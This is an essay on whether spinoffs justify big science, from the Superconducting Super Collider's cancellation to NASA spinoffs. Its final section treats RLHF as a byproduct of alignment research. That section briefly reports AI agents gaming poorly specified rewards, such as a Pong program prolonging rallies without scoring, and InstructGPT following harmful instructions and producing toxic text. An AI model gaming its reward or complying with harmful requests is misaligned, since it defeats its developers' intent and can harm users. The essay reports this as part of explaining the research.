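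Student numbers did not obviously fall. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist who had worked on the theory behind the SSC, told Hsu that enrolment in introductory physics had risen markedly, with about 120 students in his autumn course. Some of them were only meeting a science requirement, and one course at one university is very little evidence. The rest of Hsu's article is also weak evidence, because it records a few people's impressions when the effects of the cancellation had hardly begun. Most graduate students had not been working on the SSC, and fewer jobs in physics were available anyway. A much better test would be to track former SSC workers over ten years and compare them with physicists from projects that survived.

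### Whether another field could train them for less

According to Webre, particle physics received 6.6 percent of the $9.0 billion that the American federal government spent on basic science in 1988, but its 600 doctoral students were only 0.6 percent of those in science. The government therefore spent about $990,000 that year for each doctoral student in particle physics, compared with about $85,000 for each one in the other sciences.

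Most of that money paid for accelerators and research rather than teaching, and the count leaves out post-docs, engineers and technicians who also learned on the job. Still, to justify the spending by training alone, a student in particle physics would have to be worth almost twelve times as much as one in chemistry or biology. The LHC also cost more than its training was worth. It cost €13.5 billion, or about €367,000 for each person trained, and even with the original premium the training is worth only about €150,000 per person.

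Martin and Irvine (1981), in *Spin-Off from Basic Science*, treated training as one of the chief economic effects of basic research, along with technological spinoffs. They asked people who had studied radio astronomy in Britain what their training was worth in later jobs. Radio astronomers also learn electronics, programming and how to find a faint signal in heavy noise, and their telescopes cost far less than a collider. This approach shares a weakness with the CERN surveys, because former students can say whether they use what they learned but can only guess what they would have learned in a different laboratory.

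The best reason to think particle physics offers special training is the size of its collaborations, since few students in other fields work with thousands of people from dozens of countries. Bianchin and colleagues found that people who had left the field valued this experience almost exactly as much as programming. But a salary premium over other physicists doesn't show that employers would pay more for this experience than for a doctorate in astronomy or climate science, and a premium measured without a comparison group shows even less. To test this, a study would need a control group that included people from those fields.

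## Spinoff claims and the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider

Supporters of the SSC told Congress that it would help treat cancer, improve superconducting magnets and make American industry more competitive. Congress funded the project for several years, then cancelled it in October 1993, after contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel in Texas. Some observers thought the promises of spinoffs had hurt the project's chances, but the votes and debates suggest that they mattered much less than the cost.

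### What the machine was for and what it cost

The SSC's main task was to find the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists needed to explain why other particles have mass. Nobody knew how heavy it was, so the designers chose an energy high enough to be fairly sure of finding either the Higgs or whatever gave particles mass in its place. About 10,000 superconducting magnets would have steered two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 53-mile tunnel. The beams would have collided at 40 trillion electronvolts, nearly three times the energy for which CERN designed the LHC.

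American physicists also wanted to overtake Europe, where CERN had just discovered two important particles first. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), Ronald Reagan's science adviser told them that if they recommended scrapping a troubled collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, he would support a replacement costing about ten times as much. They accepted, and Reagan approved the SSC in January 1987.

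The estimates below come from Webre, from Jeffreys, who wanted Congress to cancel the project, and from the historian Daniel Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC*.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | $4.4 billion | Energy Department estimate in 1988 prices |
| 1987–88 | $5.3 billion | The same estimate with expected inflation |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Department's budget request for 1990 |
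| 1990 | $8.25 billion | Official estimate after design changes, still in use in 1992 |
| 1990 | $11.8 billion | Department's independent cost staff, including $2.5 billion of related spending |
| 1993 | almost $11 billion | Estimate after President Clinton proposed building it more slowly |

The collider's cost roughly doubled, from $5.3 billion to $11 billion. The starting figure often given, $4.4 billion, leaves out inflation, so it overstates the increase. Part of the increase came from changes the laboratory needed to make the collider perform as originally promised. Clinton's plan then added three years to the schedule, which reduced the annual cost but raised the total.

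Webre had warned of this in 1988. The Energy Department's four previous accelerators had gone over budget by an average of 46 percent. The same overrun on $5.3 billion would give $7.7 billion, not far below the official figure two years later.

When the project ended, the federal government had spent $1.6 billion on it and Texas $409 million.

### What supporters promised

The leading physicists behind the SSC treated spinoffs as a secondary argument for it. In 1985 Sheldon Glashow and Leon Lederman, then the director of Fermilab, wrote that "simply the need to know" compelled them to build a bigger accelerator. But according to Pell, in *The "Opinion Splitter"*, they also argued that technological spinoffs and national pride helped to justify the price. At congressional hearings, Lederman likewise said that the main justification was curiosity but also claimed large practical benefits.

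Supporters promised that one of the small accelerators feeding the main ring would also supply protons to a cancer treatment centre on the site. This was reasonable, since doctors elsewhere were already treating patients with proton beams. Claims about MRI were much less accurate. Lederman exaggerated when he told the House Budget Committee that work on magnets for Fermilab and other accelerators had "enabled" it. W. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary of energy, then told another committee that work on the SSC's own magnets had made MRI possible. That was impossible, because hospitals were using superconducting scanners years before Reagan approved the SSC.

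Supporters also said that the SSC's magnets would lead to better power generation and to trains that float above their tracks. Jeffreys and other critics replied that industry could develop better magnets for far less money.

The broadest promises were about the economy. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana defended the project in *Can the US Afford the Super Collider?*, a pair of opposing articles in The Christian Science Monitor in August 1992. He wrote that half of the country's national product came from the scientific research of the previous 30 years, and invited readers to imagine what future research would bring. He gave no source for the figure, which covered all of science, not just colliders. Representative Vic Fazio of California made a more specific claim in the House debate of June 1993, but supported it no better. AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super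 Collider Funding* (1993) quotes him as saying that the history of particle physics showed "beyond a doubt" that the payoffs would be enormous.

Apart from any spinoffs, the SSC was attractive because it provided jobs. The SSC laboratory said it had placed about 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth nearly $800 million. Johnston had opposed the project until General Dynamics agreed to make magnets for it at a large factory in Louisiana, though Kevles writes that Johnston also became genuinely enthusiastic about the Higgs boson.

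### The Congressional Budget Office's calculation

In a 1988 study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre tried to identify the SSC's likely spinoffs. Earlier government programmes had advanced a technology most when the agency used it or bought a large share of the output. Even then, a single programme was rarely responsible for all of the technology's development. He concluded that the SSC was "unlikely to result in more than one or two major technological developments".

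Superconducting magnets were the best candidate for a spinoff. The SSC needed about 10,000 of them, and American manufacturers were making only 400 to 600 a year. This raised the hope that the SSC would do for superconductors what Apollo and Minuteman had done for computer chips.

Webre tested that hope by estimating how much cheaper such a large order could make a magnet. Labour accounted for about 17 percent of the cost. Another 10 percent went on manufacturing expenses such as storage and rejected parts. If experience and automation saved a fifth of both, the price would fall by:

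0.2 × (17 + 10) = 5.4 percent

Superconducting cable made up another 30 percent of the cost, and raw materials were about half of that. Saving 20 to 40 percent of the other half would cut the magnet's price by a further 3 to 6 percent. The two savings total 8 to 11 percent, but Webre gave the total as 10 to 15 percent under the most optimistic assumptions. Webre thought even this was too little to create many new uses; early computer chips had fallen in price far more steeply.

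He also thought the order could harm the industry. For a few years the SSC would need so many magnets that other customers might be unable to get any and might switch to designs that did not need them. The orders would then stop, leaving manufacturers with large factories and few buyers. The work also would not help much with the newly discovered ceramic superconductors. These had more commercial promise because they worked at higher temperatures, but making them required different skills.

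Webre added that spending a similar sum on other technological research might also produce substantial advances. He was less sceptical about past spinoffs, and gave Fermilab too much credit when he wrote that building the Tevatron had created a superconducting cable industry, which in turn "permitted" MRI.

### Physicists who objected

Some of the harshest critics of the spinoff promises were other physicists. James Krumhansl of Cornell, a past president of the American Physical Society, called the claims about spinoffs from the SSC and particle physics "fictitious and ethically irresponsible". Philip Anderson of Princeton, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on condensed matter (solids and liquids), was dismayed to see officials "deliberately misleading Congress and the public with these false claims".

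Both quotations appear in the article that The Christian Science Monitor printed opposite Johnston's. A reader's letter in the newspaper's *The State of the US Science and Space-Research Programs* identifies the article's author as Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas. Bumpers had led attempts in the Senate to end the project, so he had a reason to pick the most damaging remarks, but he does not seem to have distorted them. Kevles gives a longer and harsher version of Anderson's statement, in which Anderson also criticised particle physicists he admired for "sitting by and acquiescing".

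Bumpers made a misleading claim of his own. He wrote that the SSC would cost $70 billion over 30 years, including compound interest on the money the government would have to borrow. That implies an interest rate of about 7.4 percent a year. At that rate, $70 billion 30 years later was worth $8.25 billion at the time, which was the official price.

Anderson also had an interest in the outcome, and was open about it. He wrote in *The Case Against the SSC* that he opposed the project only because it competed for resources that he thought other work needed more. In 1989 he told Congress that, dollar for dollar, his own field, condensed-matter physics, had "spun off a lot more billions than the particle physicists", and promised that it would continue to do so. This was also a spinoff argument. It had better evidence, since the field includes the study of semiconductors, but it was still a forecast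 based on past successes.

Physicists as a whole were divided on the SSC. Pell mentions that one physicist surveyed members of the American Physical Society by letter and found them evenly split.

### The votes

In June 1989 the House easily approved $110 million to start construction. Opponents then forced a series of votes on whether to end the project. The table lists the main votes, from Kevles and from Physics Today's *Good News for the SSC as Senate Approves Funds and Magnets Work* (1992).

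| Date | Chamber | To end the SSC | To keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Senate | 37 | 62 |
| 17 June 1992 | House | 232 | 181 |
| 3 August 1992 | Senate | 32 | 62 |
| 24 June 1993 | House | 280 | 150 |
| 30 September 1993 | Senate | 42 | 57 |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 282 | 143 |

In 1992 the Senate voted to keep the project and the House accepted that decision. In 1993 negotiators from the two chambers again agreed to fund it in full, but this time the House rejected their agreement on 19 October. The negotiators met again two days later and, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993), agreed to end the SSC and use the $640 million meant for that year's construction to close it down.

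The Senate passed the final bill by 89 to 11, but the bill covered the government's whole budget for energy and water projects, so the vote does not show how many senators opposed the collider. A month earlier, 57 senators had voted to keep it.

### Why the House turned against it

Johnston and several analysts blamed the SSC's defeat on new House members, many of whom had campaigned on cutting spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) counts 81 of the 113 voting newcomers against the project. But Kevles found that the other members also opposed it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost even if no newcomer had voted. If the newcomers had split in the same proportion as the other members, the opponents would have had only about eight fewer votes.

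The deficit affected both groups. The government was borrowing about $300 billion a year, and the $640 million for the SSC was about 0.2 percent of that. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who visited dozens of legislators to argue for the project, thought many of them needed a symbolic cut and chose something that neither they nor their voters understood or cared about.

Rising costs and poor management made the SSC a good symbol of wasteful government spending. In 1989 officials said they would not build it if it cost more than $5.9 billion. By 1993 they were struggling to explain to Congress why they had no accounting system that could track the spending accurately. Physicists and the engineers brought in from defence contractors also clashed over how to run the project.

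Overruns alone cannot explain the cancellation, because the LHC went more than 40 percent over budget and survived, according to *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the SSC by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb. CERN had an experienced team, an existing laboratory to build on and commitments from more than 20 countries, and its project did not face a vote on its survival every year. Riordan and colleagues think that a smaller American collider, at Fermilab or Brookhaven, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long before CERN did. But they know that the Higgs turned out to be fairly light, which physicists could not count on in the early 1980s.

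The SSC's backers had expected $1.7 billion from other countries, but by 1992 the only firm pledge was $50 million from India, to be paid in goods. They had hoped Japan would provide most of the money. Bumpers wrote that President Bush had personally lobbied the Japanese in January 1992, but Physics Today reports that neither Reagan nor Bush directly asked Japan's leaders to become partners.

Geography also weakened the project's political support. More than half the states had competed to host it, which gave their representatives a reason to support it until Texas won in November 1988. Orders went to 46 states, but five received most of the contract money. The space station had many of the same problems but kept its funding, which AIP attributes to the greater number of jobs it supported and their wider distribution.

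Rivalry within science intensified after 1990, when a new budget law capped spending on research and other programmes. Funding the SSC could now leave less money for others. Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who led the opposition with Jim Slattery of Kansas, told the House that federal agencies were already rejecting more than two-thirds of scientists' applications. Many liberals objected to paying for a collider while Congress was cutting social programmes, and they joined conservatives who wanted to cut spending of any kind.

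Kevles thinks the end of the Cold War mattered most in the SSC's cancellation. Nuclear physics had seemed impractical until it led to the atomic bomb, so for decades Congress paid for particle physics partly as insurance, in case it led to another such surprise. This was also a spinoff argument, and a far more successful one than those about cancer treatment or trains. It lost most of its force when the Soviet Union collapsed. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the SSC if it had strengthened national security during a scientific contest with a rival superpower, but the country no longer faced such a threat.

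Kevles's explanation fits the timing well, but the recession and the doubling of the cost came in the same few years, so one cancellation is not enough to determine which factor was decisive. The LHC's survival suggests that a collider could outlast the Cold War if several countries shared the cost.

### Whether the promises backfired

Physics Today concluded that the emphasis on practical benefits had "backfired", because it led some legislators to think the SSC's main practical purpose was to cure cancer. In 1992, Boehlert made fun of the promises by saying the SSC would not cure cancer, solve the problem of male-pattern baldness or guarantee the Chicago Cubs a World Series victory.

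It is harder to find votes that the SSC lost because of the spinoff promises. Physics Today names nobody who changed sides because of them. Boehlert said he became a vocal opponent after Krumhansl told him that the SSC's value was "highly overrated", a remark that might have referred to the spinoffs, the physics or both.

The timing also suggests that the promises had little effect on the result. The Scientist's *SSC Debate* reports that supporters were already making broad claims about medical uses in 1989, when they won easily. Anderson was attacking such claims that same year. In 1993 the two sides were making much the same arguments about spinoffs, but the SSC lost by nearly two to one. The differences from 1989 were the price, the economy, the evidence of bad management and the international situation.

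Opponents hardly needed to discuss spinoffs in the last debates. Slattery said the vote was about money. Fred Upton of Michigan called the collider "a want, not a need", though he accepted that it would have some scientific benefit. If these members had believed that the SSC would pay for itself, its price would not have been much of an objection. The promises of spinoffs therefore did not persuade enough people.

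Spinoff claims may have made it harder to raise money abroad. In the 1989 debate, both sides wanted other countries to share the cost, but neither was willing to share the spinoffs. Supporters were telling Congress that the SSC would give American industry an advantage over its competitors, so they could hardly offer Japan the same technology in return for a billion dollars. It is unclear how much money the project lost as a result, because Japan also had political and economic troubles of its own and correctly suspected that the official price was too low.

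After the cancellation, the Christian Science Monitor editorial *A Collider's Crash* said that boosters who sold the SSC in economic terms "did physics no favor". It argued that the collider was scientifically justified, but that the public would have become disillusioned with basic science if the promised jobs and competitiveness had not materialized. That is a good reason for honesty, but an honest campaign would probably have lost too. Boehlert told the House in October 1993 that the SSC was "good science" that the country could not afford.

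After the SSC was cancelled, a National Research Council committee assessed one of its promised spinoffs, proton therapy for cancer, separately from the collider. Builders had finished the SSC's linear accelerator after the vote, and Kevles wrote in early 1995 that it would supply protons for cancer treatment. But the committee, which Texas had asked for advice on how to use the site, had already rejected the idea because it would have been expensive and the site was too far from the region's established medical centres.

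## The objection that byproducts could be funded directly

The committee that advised Texas judged the SSC's proton therapy on its own merits. In August 1992 Senator Bumpers had demanded the same test for everything the SSC's supporters promised. He wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that the country could get every claimed spinoff "at a fraction of its cost by funding the spinoff applications directly". By this reasoning, if Congress wants better magnets, it should pay people to make them.

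Bumpers gave no figures, and because his claim covers every spinoff, one exception would refute it. A more careful version of the objection goes like this:

1. The only reason to fund the programme is its byproducts.
2. The direct route would produce the same byproducts, or others worth at least as much, for less money.
3. A government with two ways to get the same benefit should choose the cheaper one.
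4. So the government should take the direct route and not fund the programme.

The words "or others worth at least as much" mean that the critic only has to show that the money would have bought something as good. Without them, a defender of CERN could answer that no grant scheme would have produced the World Wide Web.

Critics of Apollo had reasoned similarly. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attacked the programme in *The Moon-Doggle* in 1964. Looking back on the book in *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) wrote that the greatest benefits of spaceflight, such as weather satellites and intelligence gathering, had all come from near the Earth, and that uncrewed craft were cheaper and safer. Governments can fund weather satellites without also paying for a Moon landing.

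The economic historian Robert Fogel challenged the belief that railways made American growth possible. He concluded that without them, canals and wagons would have carried enough goods to keep the loss under 5 percent of national output. He took up the comparison with spaceflight in *Railroads as an analogy to the space effort* (Fogel, 1966). His railway research is a reason not to credit a large programme with everything that followed it, since even railways had a fairly good substitute.

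There is less evidence for the second premise than its popularity suggests. Macauley wrote in *Resources* in 1995 that economists think funding spinoffs directly is cheaper and faster, but she cited no study comparing the two approaches. The best numbers come from NASA, which does some research specifically to improve commercial aircraft. It spent about $2.5 billion on aeronautics between 1978 and 1986, and this research contributed to more than $10 billion of aircraft sales. Pike contrasted that four-to-one ratio with the ten cents of spinoffs per dollar he had calculated for NASA as a whole.

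His comparison was unfair because he counted every sale that aeronautics research had contributed to, but counted spinoffs only if they would not have existed without NASA. Under the looser rule, about $52 billion of other spending produced about $11 billion in sales and savings, or 21 cents per dollar. Aeronautics still produced nearly twenty times as much per dollar. Neither ratio is a true return, since airlines would have bought aircraft anyway, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain after substantial correction.

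### Stuhlinger's letter

Ernst Stuhlinger, associate director for science at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, made most of the usual replies to the objection in a letter dated 6 May 1970. He was answering Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia, who had asked how he could suggest spending billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. NASA later published the letter, and the National Space Club reprinted it.

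In *Why Explore Space?*, Stuhlinger (1970) tells the story of a German count who gave generously to the poor but also supported a man who ground lenses. The townspeople, suffering from plague, thought the count was wasting his money. But the man's work helped produce the microscope, which did more for the sick than the count could have by giving away everything he could spare.

Stuhlinger called the story only "supposedly true", and nobody tells stories about the counts whose lens grinders found nothing. The story also isn't about a spinoff, because the count paid for better lenses and got them. To match the case for Mars, he would have had to pay for something else, such as a tall tower, in the hope that building it would lead to the invention of the microscope.

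The letter's most concrete promise has a similar problem. Stuhlinger expected satellites that monitored crops, soil and rainfall to increase the world's harvests by many billions of dollars a year. That was a good reason to build such satellites, but, as Etzioni would have pointed out, they stay in orbit around the Earth. Stuhlinger went much further and claimed that the spinoffs of a Mars voyage alone would be worth many times its cost, but he offered no estimate to support this.

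### Benefits nobody can name in advance

A government can't directly fund a technology nobody has thought of. Arthur Laufer wrote in a Caltech magazine that the search for new technology is often best approached "by indirection". He quoted Charles Kettering, the inventor of the car's self-starter, who defined basic research as something you will start too late if you wait until you have to do it.

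This is a fair point about unexpected benefits, but it doesn't answer the objection for the spinoffs that advocates promise. If a witness can tell Congress that a collider will lead to better cancer treatment, Congress can fund cancer treatment directly. The reply covers only the benefits that the witness cannot name, and advocates can say little about those except that some will probably appear.

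The reply justifies favouring one project over others only if there is evidence that the project produces more unexpected spinoffs per dollar. Webre found no such evidence for the SSC in his 1988 study. He expected most of its spinoffs to be unpredictable, but he thought it was no more likely than any other major laboratory to produce an important advance, except in magnets. He wrote that Congress might expect science as a whole to repay the country, but that the likelihood of a single project doing so was "quite small".

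If nobody knows which science will prove useful, one reasonable strategy, according to Webre, is to spread the money evenly. The SSC would have concentrated it. Construction would have taken about $600 million a year for six years, or 6 to 7 percent of all federal spending on basic research, and would have doubled the share going to particle physics. Complete ignorance about where the surprises will come from is therefore an argument for research in general, and something of an argument against very large projects. (Orzel's preference for a thousand small projects over one collider rests on much the same idea.)

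Between 1970 and 1988, the life sciences' share of federal basic research funding rose from 36 to 47 percent, while the share for particle physics fell from 11.9 to 6.6 percent. Webre inferred that Congress thought biology more likely to produce usable results. If Congress was right, we can partly predict which fields will produce unplanned benefits, and defenders of colliders can't argue that nobody knows where those benefits will come from.

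### Extreme requirements

Ordinary customers stop paying for improvements once a product is good enough for everyday use, but astronauts going to the Moon need more than that. Stuhlinger argued that Apollo's demands for precision and reliability had forced engineers to find new materials and methods, which other industries could then use.

Apollo's computer shows that this can happen. But the reply works only if a programme demands something other customers don't yet demand, those customers want it afterwards, and nobody else was about to ask for it. Apollo's chips do poorly on the last condition, because the Air Force was ordering chips for Minuteman at almost the same time.

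Unusual requirements are also less likely to produce something widely useful, because fewer people share them. In 1990 Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues used patents to trace the spinoffs of space research and concluded, in a passage that Pike quotes, that the rate was "very low in highly specialized space projects". Kantor and Whalley's finding that Apollo's contractors did not become measurably more productive is consistent with this. So is the difference between colliders, which are large and expensive, and hospital accelerators, which need to be small and cheap. JPL's camera chip was more widely useful because space probes and phones both need small cameras that use little power. The most promising programmes for spinoffs are therefore those that need something a few years before ordinary customers do.

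A government can also set a demanding requirement without a mission. For example, it could promise to buy a thousand hospital magnets from the first company to make them at half the current weight, and the company would be working on a problem that hospitals have. The reply therefore supports demanding customers in general, and a space agency is only one of them. To show that the space agency is the better customer, an advocate would need cases in which ordinary purchasing had stopped producing improvements and a mission's orders led to new ones.

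### A goal people will work for

Stuhlinger thought engineers often make more progress indirectly, because a difficult goal "fires the imagination" and brings out their best efforts. He may be right that a Moon lander inspires people more than a better sewing machine. A shared goal might also make funders more patient, since they know that reaching Mars will take longer than one budget cycle.

An ambitious scientific goal does not seem to guarantee patient funding. The Superconducting Super Collider and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had the same goal, but only the LHC survived, probably because CERN's member states had made longer commitments. Such commitments could protect almost any kind of research.

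Attracting talent to a project is a benefit only if those people would otherwise have done something less useful. Apollo seems to have attracted many people who were already inventing things elsewhere. It is also hard to argue that space is uniquely inspiring, since plenty of people devote their careers to curing cancer.

Macauley suggested comparing the inspiration that space spending provides with what the same money would buy directly. In the mid-1990s, $1 billion would have paid for the entire college education of about 20,000 students. If a quarter of them would not otherwise have gone into science, paying for college would have added 5,000 scientists. An extra $1 billion for space would have to draw about 5,000 young people into science to do as well. The one-in-four figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many people space spending draws into science.

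She extended the comparison to foreign aid. Some supporters valued the space station partly as a way to help Russia, but $1 billion would have doubled direct American aid to the countries of the former Soviet Union.

### Where the money would go

The most practical reply in Stuhlinger's letter is that cancelling the Mars voyage would not feed anyone. Congress approves each agency's budget separately, so if it refused NASA's request, the government would not collect the money unless another agency's approved increase absorbed it. He calculated that an average taxpayer with an income of $10,000 was paying about $30 a year for space.

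He was right that savings don't automatically go to the best cause. But the taxpayer would have kept the $30, which is worth $30 to the taxpayer. Suppose that when Congress cuts a programme, 30 percent of the money goes to other research that returns three dollars for each dollar spent, and the rest goes back to taxpayers at face value. Each dollar cut then produces:

0.3 × $3 + 0.7 × $1 = $1.60

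The programme would have to return more than $1.60 per dollar to be worth keeping, or more than $1 if none of the money reached other research. Stuhlinger's reply lowers the threshold, but a programme that produces 10 or 20 cents of spinoffs per dollar falls short of both figures.

The true percentage depends on the budget rules at the time, so the evidence has to come from what legislatures did after earlier cuts. Webre warned that the Superconducting Super Collider might crowd out other basic research unless Congress increased other agencies' budgets. The 1990 spending cap made crowding out more likely, but Congress spent the first savings from cancelling construction on closing the project down.

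Stuhlinger could fairly say that he didn't control the aid budget, and he told Sister Mary Jucunda that he would gladly pay more tax to feed hungry children. Members of Congress have less of an excuse, because they vote on both the space and aid budgets.

### Byproducts as a discount

If people value a programme's purpose for itself, its byproducts need to cover only part of the cost. Suppose a collider costs $10 billion and its credited byproducts are worth $2 billion. A country that built it only for the byproducts would lose $8 billion. But if people also want the physics, the byproducts offset 20 percent of the cost, and the collider is worth building as long as the physics is worth more than $8 billion.

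The cost of funding the byproducts directly still affects the size of the discount. If the government would otherwise have bought them for $500 million, the collider saves it only $500 million.

| What happens without the collider | Discount | What the physics must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays for the byproducts | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| The government buys them directly | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

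If the physics is worth $9 billion, the right decision depends on which row is correct. Other projects also have byproducts. If an equally expensive telescope had the same discount, the choice between the two would depend on the relative merits of astronomy and particle physics.

The objection shows that byproducts can't be the whole justification for a collider, because a government that wanted only the byproducts would be paying $10 billion for something it could get for half a billion. But anyone who wants to know what happens when protons collide at very high energies needs the collider anyway, so the byproducts still count as a discount on its cost.

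For NASA between 1978 and 1986, Pike's figures give a discount of at most 9 percent, so everything else the agency did had to be worth about $49 billion to justify the spending. The Milan economists' figures for the LHC give a discount of nearly 98 percent, even without the non-use value. But much of that discount comes from training, which scholarships could also provide, so it might be considerably smaller once direct funding is taken into account.

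Stefano Forte, who helped to produce those figures, treats the economic benefits as a discount on the cost of the research. He told Symmetry that if people cared only about a big construction project, spinoffs and students' future earnings, there would be no fundamental physics research. He compared the research to saving the panda. Nobody would lose money if pandas died out, but many taxpayers would pay to prevent it. Webre had similarly suggested in 1988 that some particle physics might become "part of the culture, not the economy", like theories about the extinction of the dinosaurs.

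### Suspicious convergence

Stuhlinger believed that the voyage to Mars would do more to relieve problems such as hunger than many of the aid projects people were debating. This is a stronger claim than saying that its byproducts would offset some of its cost. It would be quite a coincidence if a mission that engineers chose for exploring Mars were also one of the best ways to feed people.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how people choose charities, calls this kind of coincidence suspicious convergence. In his example, an opera lover argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When he learns that his listener cares about human welfare, he says giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too.

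A project that is good for one aim may well be good for another, but it is rarely the best for both. Suppose the scientific value of 1,000 possible research projects and their value as sources of technology both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The best project scientifically would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in scientific value, but only about 1.6 above average as a source of technology. That is better than roughly 95 percent of the projects, but about fifty others would be better sources of technology.

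Counting byproducts as a discount on a project's cost requires only that good science tends to have useful byproducts. The objection matters when an advocate claims that a project chosen for its science is also the best way to get the byproducts. That claim can still be true, especially if there are few alternatives or the scientific and practical aims are nearly the same. An advocate's enthusiasm doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to check whether the advocate has compared the alternatives. Stuhlinger's letter contains no such comparison.

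One can also ask advocates what they would change if byproducts were the goal. By Pike's figures, NASA would then move money from spaceflight to aeronautics. If the goal were to relieve hunger, it would launch crop satellites before sending anyone to Mars. Someone who cites these benefits but would resist such changes presumably wants the mission for other reasons. Critics such as Anderson, who recommended his own field, deserve the same scrutiny.

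### Wilson's testimony

Robert Wilson, Fermilab's first director, was more open about his reasons. In April 1969, a year before Stuhlinger wrote his letter, he defended the laboratory's first accelerator before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Perricone, in *Some Words of Wilson*, dates the hearing to 16 April, while Fermilab's *This Month in Physics History* (2018) gives 17 April. Senator John Pastore asked whether the accelerator had anything to do with the country's security, and Wilson said it did not. When Pastore asked again, Wilson answered that it had to do with "the dignity of men, our love of culture".

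Pastore then asked whether the accelerator would help the country compete with the Russians. Wilson conceded that it might in the long run, by developing technology, but otherwise he compared it to painting, sculpture and poetry. He said it had nothing to do directly with defending the country "except to make it worth defending".

Wilson had himself proposed proton therapy in 1946, a better spinoff than most witnesses have had to offer, but he did not mention it in this exchange. Bumpers's objection would not have applied to Wilson's argument, because Wilson was not asking Congress to pay for byproducts.

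Fermilab counts Wilson as the most important of a handful of physicists who convinced Congress of the laboratory's value. His candour may have mattered less than his admirers think. If Kevles is right, Congress was still funding particle physics partly for national security, regardless of what Wilson told Pastore.

At the end of his letter, Stuhlinger came close to Wilson's position. He enclosed a photograph of the Earth taken from Apollo 8 and wrote that it might be the most important result of the space programme so far, because it had shown people how limited and precious their planet was. He might have done better to start with this cultural benefit.

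Wilson's argument is also incomplete, because it gives no indication of how much to spend. Fermilab's first large accelerator cost $819 million to build, in 1988 prices, which is much more than it costs to support poets. A senator who accepted all of the testimony could still have asked whether the same money would do more for the nation's culture if spent on orchestras or several telescopes.

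## How learning from human feedback went from alignment method to product technology

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Its main byproduct is more capable AI. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about the dangers of future AI, showed in 2017 that RLHF could work on difficult tasks. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

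Space agencies want as much credit as they can get for their spinoffs. In the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is often critics who say the spinoff was large, because they think the research sped up a dangerous technology. The researchers reply that most of that progress would have happened anyway.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn more of a numerical reward. This works well for a game that already has a score. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. With a rough formula, the robot often earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. The paper connected this problem to wider concerns about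 AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, gives each clip a score and uses the scores to predict the choice:

chance that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, the robot learns to move in ways that score highly, which produces new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do one backflip after another.

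The researchers had to gather the comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them only at the beginning, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which made for long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues built on an existing idea. They cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour's group. They added evidence that the method could work with large neural networks, on much harder tasks, and at low cost, since 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

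### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its language model of 2020, to predict the next word of text from the internet. If a user typed a question, the model might continue with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
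2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The language model responded to new prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and training made high-scoring responses more likely.

The third step also included a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of the first:

training score = predicted reward − β × log(probability of the response now ÷ its probability after step 1)

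The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model would be more likely to drift towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

People preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. RLHF made the model better at the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about, but worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues, who belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, call such losses an alignment tax, meaning the performance or money lost by making a system aligned. They removed much of the loss by mixing some of the original training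 text back in. They concluded that for the customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, but it would usually follow harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at doing what users asked, which is what a company selling it would want.

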